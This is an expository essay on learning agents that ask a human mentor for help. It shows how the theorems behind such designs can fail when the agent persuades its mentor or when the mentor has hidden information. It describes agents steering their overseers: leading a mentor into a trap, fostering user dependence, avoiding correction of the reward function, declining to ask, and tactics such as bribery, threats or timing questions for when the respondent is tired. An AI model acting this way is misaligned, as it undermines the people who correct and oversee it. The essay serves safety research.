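# Agents that can influence the mentor they ask: incentives, broken guarantees and repairs

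## Agents that ask a mentor, and how they can change the answers

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward after each action. Most of these agents learn by trial and error, but in some settings a single error can do permanent damage. For those settings, some researchers have proposed agents that stop when they are unsure and let a mentor choose the action. The mentor, which some authors call an advisor or teacher, is usually a person but can also be trusted software. Several of these designs come with theorems showing, roughly, that the agent ends up doing at least as well as the mentor, or that it very probably avoids disasters the mentor would avoid.

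A guarantee of that form is only as good as the mentor's judgement. An agent that works beside a person for months influences what they see, how closely they check and what they come to regard as normal. If the agent's conduct can change the mentor's answers, a guarantee that the agent will be as good as the mentor may be very weak.

### Why an agent would ask

An agent that learns only by trial and error can fall into a trap, a state from which it can never win back the long-run value it has lost, and no better algorithm removes this flaw. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a very small example. The agent starts in a state where action *a* gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while action *b* moves it to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, *a* and *b* swap roles. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart before its first move. If it picks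 *a* with probability *p*, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second, and at least one of these probabilities is a half or more. Every algorithm therefore loses, on average, about half or more of the available reward in at least one of the two worlds.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to permanent high reward, so the agent cannot ignore it, but it might also lead to permanent low reward, so the agent cannot risk it.

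Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or is regularly reset to the start. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees for broad classes of such environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. This is harmless in a simulator but dangerous in surgery, and Plaut and colleagues note that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

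The remaining option is knowledge from outside. Kosoy argues that for any task people can already do, the knowledge exists and the difficulty is getting it into the machine. Engineers can try to write it down as a formal specification, but much of what a surgeon or a pilot knows is partly intuitive and hard to write down. Keeping a person in the loop avoids that step. Plaut and colleagues consider settings where people already work alongside the machine, such as a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky situations, or a backup driver in an autonomous car.

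### The query loop

In this theory, the history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A world-model is a hypothesis about the environment that gives the probability of each observation and reward after a given history and action. A query is a step at which the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

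*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose loop includes every part of the mentor setup. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It estimates. The agent holds a probability for each world-model and for each mentor-model, a mentor-model being a guess at the mentor's policy. It draws one of each at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world from the present history on. It also computes how well it could do by itself if the worst of its most probable world-models were true.
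2. It asks or acts. If the mentor's figure beats the agent's own by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's own worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent does.
3. It observes the action taken, what happened next and the reward.
4. It updates. Observations and rewards shift the probabilities of the world-models at every step. The mentor's choice shifts the probabilities of the mentor-models, but only on steps where the agent asked.

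Cohen and Hutter call the agent pessimistic because it plans for the worst case. They prove that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero over time.

Other designs use the same loop but change when the agent asks. Kosoy's agent asks when it cannot establish that its intended action is safe. The agent of Plaut and colleagues asks when the current state is far, by some distance measure, from the states it already knows about. In Kosoy's design and in Cohen and Hutter's, the mentor's choice takes effect directly, whereas in Plaut and colleagues' design the mentor demonstrates an action and the agent then makes its own choice.

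An agent can influence its mentor between queries, because its actions become part of the history that the mentor also experiences. Cohen and Hutter allow a history-dependent mentor, whose choices may depend on everything that has happened, while Kosoy's advisor is stationary, so its choices depend only on the current state.

### Discounting and value

To compare a policy that pays now with one that pays later, the theory weights rewards by a discount, written γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. Cohen and Hutter define the value of a policy, in a given world-model and from a given history, as

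value = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The factor 1 − γ is a matter of convenience. With rewards between 0 and 1 it keeps the value between 0 and 1, and it makes a steady reward of 0.5 worth exactly 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 0.1, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of a reward now, and the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total weight.

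### A running example

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. At each step, an agent has three options.

| Action | Reward at that step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 0.5 | Nothing changes |
| File a report | 0.5 | Nothing changes, unless it is the tenth report in a row |
| Take the shortcut | 0.9 | Every later step pays 0.01, whatever the agent does |

The shortcut leads into a trap. At first the mentor is sound. It works carefully 90% of the time, files a report 10% of the time, and never takes the shortcut. But ten reports in a row convince the mentor that the shortcut is a good idea, and it takes the shortcut every time from then on.

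With a discount of 0.9, the sound mentor's policy has a value of about 0.5, since it earns 0.5 at every step. The value is approximate because the mentor could file ten reports in a row unaided, though the chance of that in any given ten steps is one in ten billion. The persuaded mentor earns 0.9 once and 0.01 at every later step. The later rewards have a discounted sum of 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so the total is 0.99, and scaling by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 gives a value of 0.099. The ten reports have therefore cut the value of the mentor's policy to about a fifth of what it was.

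The size of that loss depends on how much the agent values the future. With discount factor γ, the shortcut is worth 0.9 − 0.89γ, which exceeds 0.5 when γ is below about 0.45. An agent with a γ that low would be right, by its own objective, to take the shortcut.

The agent can't detect the change in the mentor from its rewards, because filing a report earns exactly the same reward as careful work. The sound mentor also files reports quite often, so no single report stands out. Suppose the agent files ten reports and then hands every later decision to the mentor. Measured from the start, this policy is worth about 0.36, because the first ten steps earn 0.5 each and carry 65 per cent of the weight, and the persuaded mentor controls the rest. Measured from the eleventh step, it is worth 0.099, the same as the mentor's own policy. An agent that follows the persuaded mentor into the trap therefore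 still satisfies a guarantee to match its mentor from that step on.

### Ability, side effect and incentive

An agent can have the ability to change the mentor's answers and never use it. For example, a system that decides when to call the doctor who oversees AI surgeons could hold its question until the end of a long shift and get a different answer from the one it would have got that morning. If it calls as soon as the operation becomes unfamiliar, regardless of the doctor's state, it doesn't use this ability. In the running example, every agent has the ability because any agent can file ten reports.

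Side-effect influence occurs when the agent changes the answers but gains nothing by it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who starts by asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not find it alone. Suppose the assistant then loses its signal and asks the driver for the way. The answer will be worse than it would have been a year earlier, but an assistant scored only on the length of each trip gains nothing from the change. The same is true of the agent in the running example if it earns the rewards in the table. Careful work and reports earn the same reward, so it may spend ten steps on reports for no particular reason. Afterwards the best it can do is still 0.5, by working carefully and never following the mentor again.

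An agent has an incentive to influence its mentor when changing the mentor's future answers would better serve the agent's objective. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant makes the user dependent on addictive games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy, and the ratings go up. They expect feedback that the agent can influence to become the norm in applications that rely on people. They support this with examples and argument but do not measure how often it happens.

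The scoring rule alone can determine whether the agent has an incentive to influence the mentor. Suppose the rewards in the running example are replaced with a score of 1 whenever the agent's action matches what the mentor would have done at that step, and 0 otherwise. With the sound mentor, the agent does best by working carefully every time, for an average of 0.9. With the persuaded mentor, it can score 1 at every step, but persuading the mentor takes ten steps of reports, each of which matches only one time in ten. At a discount of 0.9, persuasion is worth about 0.41, so the agent leaves the mentor alone. Above a discount of roughly 0.988, persuasion is worth more than careful work. The agent then persuades the mentor and goes on to score 1 at every step for taking the shortcut, in a world where the original task yields almost nothing.

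Oberman finds a similar dependence on horizon in a formal model of an AI that can only give advice. The model tracks the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round, this fraction decays a little and grows by an amount that depends on the message and on how much independence the person has left to lose. Oberman rewards the advisor for the person's approval in each round. The advisor's best policy is simply to answer, unless it gives enough weight to future rewards that cultivating reliance first works better. In one worked example, the best policy changes when the session goes from fifteen rounds to sixteen. Oberman calls the growth rule a deliberate caricature, so the exact number means little for any real product. But the model shows how lengthening the session can give a harmless design an incentive to cultivate reliance.

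Conversely, a system can have an incentive to influence an outcome but no means of doing so. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) treats a system that answers questions and earns reward for correct answers. If people read an answer and act on it, their actions may make it come true, so the system has an incentive to give self-fulfilling prophecies. The proposed remedy is to choose at random whether to read each answer or reward it. Nobody acts on the rewarded answers, so the system still has the incentive but can't act on it.

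These distinctions matter for choosing a repair. A theorem that needs an unchanged mentor fails once the mentor changes, whether or not the agent profited. Taking away the incentive therefore leaves the side effects in place, whereas taking away the ability deals with both. Designs that seal the operator in with the agent aim at the incentive: they try to leave the agent no reason to influence the world outside, though it can still influence the operator it communicates with. (The operator is the person who reads the agent's output and gives it reward, and may or may not be the mentor.)

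### Early history

The worry about agents asking for help arose separately from the idea itself. García and Fernández (2015), in a survey of safe reinforcement learning, trace the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. The name "ask for help" comes from Clouse's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), which later papers usually date to 1997.

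Clouse tried two rules for when to ask. One spread the requests evenly over training. The other had the learner ask when it was uncertain, which Clouse took to mean that its estimates of the long-run reward from each available action were nearly equal. Under both rules, the learner carried out the teacher's action as if it had chosen that action itself, and learned from the reward that followed. García and Fernández note that the uncertainty rule gives odd results in mazes, because a wrong turn adds only a few steps and the estimates are therefore always close together, however well the learner knows the maze. The difficulties they discuss for methods of this family concern when to ask and how to measure confidence, not the learner's effect on the teacher.

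Armstrong (2015) studies that effect in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, which he believed to be the first formal treatment of the problem. His agent asks people what it should value. In his example, it is evenly split between two views of what is right, baking cakes and causing deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which view is correct, and it has worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will come to value only cake and bake one, for a utility of 1. If it does not ask, it stays evenly split, causes three deaths and counts them at half weight, for a utility of 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, the same agent would give up some utility to ask.

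Armstrong also lists ways a capable agent could steer the answers. It could choose whom to ask, ask when the respondent is tired, use ambiguous words, or lead the respondent with well-chosen hypothetical cases. People react quite differently to diverting a train onto one person with a lever than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that learns from simple examples could pick whichever version suits it. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten the respondent, or take over the channel and supply the answers itself.

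An agent that asks a mentor what to do can forecast the answer and partly control the circumstances in which it asks, just as an agent that asks what to value can. Cohen and Hutter's agent makes this forecast explicitly, using the probabilities it assigns to models of the mentor.

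## What a theorem assumes about its mentor

The quickest check on a theorem about an agent that asks for help is to find out what information the mentor's policy takes as input, because the theorem covers no mentor who reacts to anything else. A real mentor's answer may depend on:

- the current state of the task and nothing else, as when a pilot reads the instruments and names the right setting
- the whole history, including what the agent did earlier, as with the mentor in the running example, whom ten reports in a row persuade
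- something the agent cannot see, such as the mentor's mood, a private conversation or a warning light that only the mentor can read
- the agent itself, as when a mentor chooses answers for their effect on what the agent will learn

### A mentor who looks only at the current state

The advisor in Kosoy's theorem receives only the current state, so Kosoy can treat the advisor as part of the environment. When the agent delegates, the advisor's policy picks an action for the current state, and the world responds as if the agent had picked it. Delegation is then one more action in an ordinary decision problem, and in a given state it always has the same probabilities of leading to each result. This fails if the agent's reports change how the mentor answers in the same state. The agent of Plaut and colleagues, which asks only in unfamiliar states, also relies on an old answer remaining good in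 nearby states.

A designer can sometimes make the assumption hold by adding information to the state. In the running example, adding a count of consecutive reports, capped at ten, is enough. The mentor's answers then depend only on the enlarged state, because it is sound at every count below ten and takes the shortcut at ten. But Kosoy also requires the mentor to avoid traps in every state, and this one enters a trap at a count of ten. The theorem still does not apply, now because the mentor violates the assumption about its quality.

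### A mentor who reacts to the whole history

The mentor of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent receives the whole history, as does the mentor in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019). The agent in that paper works in a sealed room and tries to maximise reward only within the current episode. The mentor sometimes takes over for a whole episode, and is more likely to do so the more the agent expects to learn from it. The operator is a different person, whose reactions count as part of the environment, so a reader has to check what the theorem assumes about both people.

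A mentor can react strongly to the agent and still be a fixed function of the history. The mentor in the running example follows the same rule before and after the ten reports, and only the history changes. If the agent's hypotheses include every computable policy, they include this rule, and the theorem applies in full.

Both designs come with a proof that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, starting from the history the agent has produced. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the agent can still follow a persuaded mentor into the trap, as in the running example.

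The agent also cannot learn in time that the mentor can be persuaded. A model of an always-sound mentor and a model of the mentor in the example assign the same probability to every answer until ten reports in a row have occurred. An agent that starts out thinking the two models equally likely will still think so after a million answers without such a run.

In both designs, the history records actions, observations and rewards, but not who chose each action. This excludes an ordinary kind of mentor, one who becomes careless because the agent now does most of the work. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does include who chose each action in the history. Its agent tries to act as the mentor would, and asks the mentor when it is unsure.

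The table compares the four results. Kosoy describes delegation as the setting that Clouse called "ask for help", so one row covers both names.

| Result | What the mentor's policy takes as input | Is the true mentor among the hypotheses? | Assumption about the mentor's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning, an ask-for-help bound, from Kosoy | Current state | Yes, in one of finitely many joint hypotheses about the world and the advisor | Never enters a trap, and has at least a small fixed chance of taking a long-run optimal action, in every state |
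| Pessimistic agent, from Cohen and Hutter | History, without who chose each action | Yes, in a countable set | None |
| Boxed myopic agent, from Cohen and colleagues | History, without who chose each action | Yes, in a countable set | None |
| Online imitation, from Cohen and colleagues | History, including who chose each action | Yes, in a countable set | None |

Every row requires the true mentor to be among the hypotheses. For the last three designs, a large enough set of hypotheses meets this requirement in theory, but it makes the agent impossible to run. The boxed agent, for example, has to simulate the entire world alongside many other possible worlds. A practical version will use a much smaller set, and if that set contains only steady mentors, the requirement fails when the true mentor is persuadable.

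### A mentor who sees something the agent cannot

This invented example uses Cohen and Hutter's definitions. A machine has a button, and at each step there is a 50% chance that a hazard is present. Pressing the button succeeds if the hazard is absent and fails otherwise. Only the mentor can see the hazard. The mentor presses when the hazard is absent and waits when it is present. The agent sees the mentor press about half the time for no visible reason, and sees every press succeed.

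Cohen and Hutter write the probability of a history as a product with two factors for each step:

P(history) = product over all steps of π(action | history so far) × ν(observation and reward | history so far, action)

The factor π depends on whoever chooses the action, and ν depends on the world. This separation lets the agent learn about the world from the mentor's steps in the same way as from its own. When the agent updates its world-models by Bayes' rule, the π factors cancel. Cohen and colleagues note that, for the boxed agent, the result does not depend on the policy.

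Now write *x* for whether the hazard is present. The true probability of one step with the button is

P(action, outcome) = sum over *x* of P(*x*) × π(action | *x*) × P(outcome | action, *x*)

The agent can't see *x*, so when the agent acts, π is the same for both values of *x* and factors out of the sum. The rest of the sum depends only on the world and can serve as ν. When the mentor acts, *x* affects both the choice and the outcome, and the sum does not split into a factor for the chooser and a factor for the world.

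| Who decides | Press and succeed | Press and fail | Wait | Success rate when pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mentor | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| An agent that always presses | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A world-model in Cohen and Hutter's form has one probability of success after a press, regardless of who presses. No single probability fits both rows, so no set of such models contains the true world, and the theorem's assumption about the world fails.

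The agent can go badly wrong as a result. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, failure 0.1 and waiting 0.6. The mentor averages 0.8, while an agent that can't see the hazard averages 0.55 by always pressing and 0.6 by always waiting. The agent considers two world-models that it initially thinks are equally likely. In one, pressing always works, and in the other, it works half the time. The agent plans for the worst case among the most probable models that together hold more than 99% of the probability.

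At first the agent considers both models plausible, so it waits and sometimes asks. Each successful press by the mentor doubles the odds that pressing always works. After seven, the odds are 128 to 1, and the agent drops the other model. It now expects to earn 1 by pressing every time, more than the mentor's 0.8, so it stops asking and presses. Its first failure, on average on the second press, rules out the model it was relying on. The agent now believes that pressing works half the time for everyone. It values the mentor's policy at 0.575, because it assumes that the mentor presses at random, and it values waiting at 0.6. It therefore waits forever and never asks again, although the mentor would earn 0.8.

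An agent that can't see the hazard earns at most 0.6 by itself, so no algorithm lets it both match this mentor and stop asking. Any theorem that guarantees both must include an assumption that excludes this case. In practice, the remedy is to let the agent see the hazard as the mentor does, or to keep the mentor in charge of the button.

Hidden information causes this problem only when it affects both the mentor's choice and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. A mood that makes the mentor cautious but doesn't affect the machine is harmless in this respect, because the mentor's answers, averaged over moods, are still a random policy that depends on the history. A private conversation does matter if, for example, the operator tells the mentor what will earn reward that day.

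The agent's behavior can also change what the mentor checks. After months without an incident, the mentor may stop checking for the hazard before pressing. The mentor's presses would then fail half the time too, and the history would record the failures but not that the mentor had stopped checking.

### What online imitation guarantees

Cohen and colleagues' imitator weights each mentor-model by how well it has predicted the mentor's choices on the steps where the imitator asked. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives that action, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

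Suppose two models remain in the running example. One predicts careful work with probability 0.9 and a report with probability 0.1, and the other predicts them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The agent then works carefully with probability 0.6, files a report with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true mentor is in the countable set of models. The mentor may choose at random and may depend on anything in the history. From this they prove that:

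- the expected sum, over all time, of the cube of the asking probability is finite, so the agent may never stop asking altogether but asks more and more rarely
- the true mentor stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight the agent gave it at the start
- as long as it stays there, the agent's action probabilities converge on the mentor's
- under a further condition, which they call fairness, an event that would be very unlikely with the mentor always in charge is also unlikely with the agent in charge

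Unlike the results for the pessimistic and boxed agents, the result about unlikely events compares the agent with a mentor who acts from the first step, so the agent can't meet that standard by first making the mentor worse. The guarantee is still only relative to the mentor, because an agent that imitates a reckless mentor will be reckless too.

The proof relies on the fact that, while the true mentor is in the leading group, the agent's own probability of an action is never higher than the mentor's. Including the steps where the agent asks, the total is at most (1 + θ) times the mentor's probability, where θ is the probability of asking. Since θ is at most 1, the imitator in the running example files a report with probability at most 0.2 at any step. The chance that it files reports at all of any ten given steps is therefore at most 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, against one in ten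 billion for the mentor alone. Adding the chance that the true mentor drops out of the group, which is at most 0.1% if α is a thousandth of w, still leaves the imitator unlikely to persuade the mentor by accident in this way.

The general bound on unlikely events is much weaker than this calculation. With three actions, a run of 100 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.0001, the bound is above 1, and so gives no information, unless the event's probability under the mentor is below roughly 10^−850,000.

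The bound on asking is similarly loose. Cohen and colleagues simulate a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator has about half a million mentor-models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem limits the sum of cubed asking probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but that sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. The evidence that the imitator rarely asks in this example therefore comes from the simulation.

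Cohen and colleagues acknowledge two main weaknesses. The set of models has to include the true model, and someone has to choose α well without knowing w. They expect that in many settings no computational model will match the real mentor exactly. They suggest that letting the mentor make every decision at first could raise the weight on the true model before the agent takes over.

The fairness condition matters most for a mentor the agent can influence. It requires that the world's response not depend on who chose the present or earlier actions, and that the mentor's answers not depend on who chose the earlier ones. The mentor in the running example meets the condition, because ten reports persuade it no matter who files them. A mentor who trusts the agent and is persuaded only by the agent's reports violates it, and so does the mentor who becomes careless as the agent takes over. In these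 two cases, the agent still learns to imitate the mentor's answers, but the result about unlikely events no longer applies.

The button also fails the fairness condition, although it responds in the same way to everyone. In the record, a press always works when the mentor chose it and works half the time when the agent did. The imitator correctly learns to press half the time, and then presses and fails on about a quarter of all steps, which never happens with the mentor in charge. Cohen and colleagues describe fairness roughly as having no access to the imitator's internals. A reader who checks only for such access would miss the problem, because the button has none.

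### A mentor who answers strategically

A mentor may also choose answers for their effect on the agent. A mentor who wants fewer interruptions might approve everything so that the agent stops asking, while one who fears being replaced might answer erratically so that it keeps asking. If the mentor settles on a plan in advance, the plan is still a fixed function of the history, and the imitation theorems cover it as long as it is among the hypotheses. Erratic answers would then keep the agent asking only for a while, because the remaining models converge on the odds of each answer and the asking probability falls. Approving everything would reduce the questions, but the agent would learn to imitate a mentor who no longer pays attention.

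The assumption that the mentor's policy is among the imitator's hypotheses is harder to meet when the mentor studies the imitator itself, for example by running a copy to predict what it will do. To keep the imitator computable, Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting the hypotheses to programs whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the history. But the imitator has to run many such programs, and a mentor who simulates it must do all that work too, so nothing ensures that the mentor's policy is in the set. A larger set would slow down the imitator, and with it the mentor's simulation. This argument is an inference from the definitions, not a result in the paper.

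A mentor who adjusts to the agent also makes designs hard to compare. Suppose one agent keeps the mentor sound, while another leads the mentor to the shortcut. Each agent matches the mentor it ends up with, so a guarantee of matching the mentor gives no reason to prefer the first agent, even though that agent earns far more.

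## Using causal influence diagrams to see whether the agent gains by changing the mentor

In the running example, ten reports benefit the agent under one scoring rule but not under another. Showing this required calculating the value of each course of action, which nobody can do for most real systems. A causal influence diagram allows a simpler check. It is a graph of decisions, chance events and objectives, with arrows that show what affects what. The arrows alone can sometimes prove that an agent has nothing to gain by changing its mentor, but they cannot prove that it has something to gain.

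### Nodes and arrows

A diagram has up to three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is a number, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of all its utility nodes. A chance node is anything else that can vary, such as the state of the task or the mentor's mood. An arrow into a chance or utility node means the node it starts from can affect the node it points to. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means the agent knows the value of the node it starts from when it chooses.

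*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) separates the graph, which contains only nodes and arrows, from the model, which adds the probabilities. Many models can therefore share one graph. A missing arrow means that none of these models has a direct effect between the two nodes, while an arrow means only that a model may have one.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts. The choice of posts is the decision, the user's opinion is a chance node and the number of clicks is the utility. Arrows run from posts to opinion, from opinion to clicks, and directly from posts to clicks. The designers want the system to earn clicks by finding suitable posts, not by making the user's opinions more extreme and so easier to predict.

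### The path criterion

For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that an incentive to control a variable X is possible if and only if the arrows lead from the decision, through X, to a utility node:

decision → … → X → … → utility

They call this an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. Both halves of the path are necessary because the agent can't affect X without a path from the decision to X, and a change in X can't alter the score without a path from X to the utility. In the recommender's diagram, the path from posts through opinion to clicks meets the condition.

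The definition behind the criterion compares two expected utilities. One is what the agent gets from its best policy. The other is what it would get if it followed the same policy but X took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*:

E[utility, with X as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[utility]

A control incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, the two differ for some *d* in some situation the agent can face.

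Suppose the agent in the running example makes one choice for the first ten steps, either careful work or ten reports, and the mentor chooses every action after that. Let X be the mentor's disposition, meaning everything about the mentor that determines how it will answer, which here is either sound or persuaded. The agent's best choice is careful work, worth about 0.5. If the agent still worked carefully but the mentor became persuaded, the total would fall to about 0.36. Because changing X changes the total, the agent has a control incentive on X. The definition counts losses as well as gains, and here the incentive is to keep the mentor sound. We therefore can't tell from a path in the diagram alone whether the agent gains by changing the mentor or by protecting it.

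In 2019, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used a broader notion, under which an agent has an incentive to control a variable if it would benefit from setting it, even if it cannot. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that this overstates the agent's incentives. By that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, although it has no way to do so. The question-answering system whose rewarded answers nobody reads has an incentive only in this broader sense, because those answers cannot change the world.

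In the criterion, "possible" means that at least one model with that graph contains the incentive. Carey and colleagues prove this by building such a model. Every variable in it is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under choice 0, the utility would drop from 1 to 0. A path therefore shows that the incentive can exist, but not that it exists in the system a designer is about to build. If there is no path, no model with that graph contains the incentive, whatever the probabilities.

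### Three positions for the mentor

A querying agent's diagram depends on how the mentor's disposition reaches the agent's objective. The table traces the path for three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Path through the mentor's disposition |
|---|---|
| The mentor chooses later actions | agent's conduct → disposition → mentor's actions → state of the task → reward |
| The mentor gives the reward | agent's conduct → disposition → reward |
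| The agent learns its objective from the mentor's answers | agent's conduct → disposition → answers → learned objective → utility |

All three graphs also contain the path the designers want, from the agent's conduct through the state of the task to the reward, and all of them admit a control incentive on the disposition.

When the mentor chooses later actions, the effect of the incentive depends on whether the reward reflects the harm. In the running example it does, so the agent does best with a sound mentor. Now suppose the reward leaves out the damage from the shortcut, so the shortcut always gives 0.9, and only the mentor may take it. Ten reports followed by the persuaded mentor's choices are then worth 0.5 × 0.651 + 0.9 × 0.349, or about 0.64, compared with 0.5 for careful work. The agent now gains by persuading the mentor, although the graph hasn't changed. A rule that reserves dangerous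 actions for the mentor can therefore give the agent a reason to influence the mentor.

When the mentor gives the reward, it is also the operator, and the path is shorter. Suppose the sound mentor pays the rewards in the original table, while the persuaded mentor gives 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. If the agent files ten reports and then collects full marks, the first ten steps earn 0.5 each and every later step earns 1. At a discount of 0.9, the first ten steps carry a weight of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651 and the rest carry 0.349, so

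value = 0.5 × 0.651 + 1 × 0.349 ≈ 0.674

Careful work forever is worth 0.5, and taking the shortcut at the first step is worth far less.

Reports give the same reward as careful work, so the gain from persuasion is 0.5 × γ¹⁰, which is positive for any γ above zero. The gain is about 0.0005 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.45 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the agent still gains from persuasion if each report gives a reward of only 0.24, much less than careful work gives.

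Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example in which influencing a user lowers the reward at first but raises it later. A system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates them at first, so the first showing earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing earns 100. If the interaction lasts more than two steps, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories every time. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have this structure, because they count each click as the user's judgement at that moment. They also show that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the person who does the scoring.

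An agent that learns its objective from the mentor's answers can control that objective by choosing whether to ask. Armstrong's agent did this when it declined to ask about cakes and deaths. This path from the decision to the objective disappears if the utility depends on what the mentor really values and the answers are only evidence of those values. The answers then affect the utility only through how the agent uses them, so the agent has no reason to change them except to make them more informative.

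### More than one decision

The criterion covers a single decision, but a querying agent decides at every step. Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision. An earlier method fixes the agent's later policy and analyses one step at a time. Later decisions then become ordinary variables, and the information links into them are treated like any other arrow. The negative half of the criterion still holds, so if no path runs from the present decision through the mentor's disposition to the utility, the agent can't gain by using that decision to change the disposition.

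The positive half is harder to extend. In the proof of Carey and colleagues, each variable on the path copies the one before it, but a later decision can't be made to copy by stipulation, so the model has to give the agent a reason to do it. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) describes this obstacle for the related question of which observations are worth having. That question has a complete answer for soluble graphs, in which relevant information involved in an earlier decision is never missing at a later one. An agent that keeps its full history meets this condition. An assistant that loses earlier conversations may not, because it may have seen signs of the mentor's disposition that it can no longer use.

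*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to a long task, one action at a time. The training method it studies scores each action on its immediate reward plus an approval score, without counting later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a path from each action to every later state and reward. Under the new method, the paths reach only the state that the action produces and the two scores for that action. If the mentor's later disposition is part of the later state, the agent has no control incentive on it, and in the running example it would gain nothing from starting a run of ten reports. The path to the immediate approval score remains, however, so a single message that sways the approver at once could still raise the agent's score. The criterion shows that the other incentives are absent, but it shows only that the remaining ones are possible, while *MONA* states its theorem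 as though they were certain to exist.

### Feedback tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the diagrams to agents whose reward function people can correct. They use the name feedback tampering for cases where the agent influences how people train or update that function. Their model distinguishes the intended reward function, which the user has in mind, from the implemented one, which computes the agent's reward at each step. The implemented function can change between steps, and the change depends on the intended function, the state and the agent's action. The agent can therefore raise its reward by a path that bypasses the task:

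action → next reward function → reward

In the example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function is wrong at first and rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the sign of a reward, one for rocks and one for diamonds. The user hopes the agent will neither avoid the correction nor step on the tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

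Each remedy removes particular arrows from the diagram of the agent's objective.

| Design | Arrows it removes | Incentive left | What the agent does in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores future states with its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its own later actions | Later reward functions → reward | Preserve the present function | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
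| Scores future states with its present reward function, and plans as if it would go on using it | The same, and later reward functions → its own later actions | None | Doesn't avoid the user, leaves the tiles alone, gathers diamonds |
| Maximises the intended function, and treats the user's feedback as evidence | Feedback → reward | Make the feedback more informative | Goes to the user, then gathers diamonds, if it knows the user is trustworthy |
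| Maximises the function that would have resulted from a fixed safe policy | Actual reward function → reward | Make the actual function more informative about the hypothetical one | Gathers diamonds, once it has learned how the user gives corrections |

A designer has to trace every path in the diagram, as the agent that foresees its own correction shows. Cutting the direct arrow from the later reward function to the reward leaves a longer path open. The agent's action affects the later reward function, which affects the agent's later action, which affects the state and so the reward. The agent therefore avoids the user to keep gathering rocks. The last two designs make the learning process uninfluenceable, meaning that its result doesn't depend on what the agent does. The agent still has an incentive to gather information, though, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that it might forcefully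 interrogate the user to get it.

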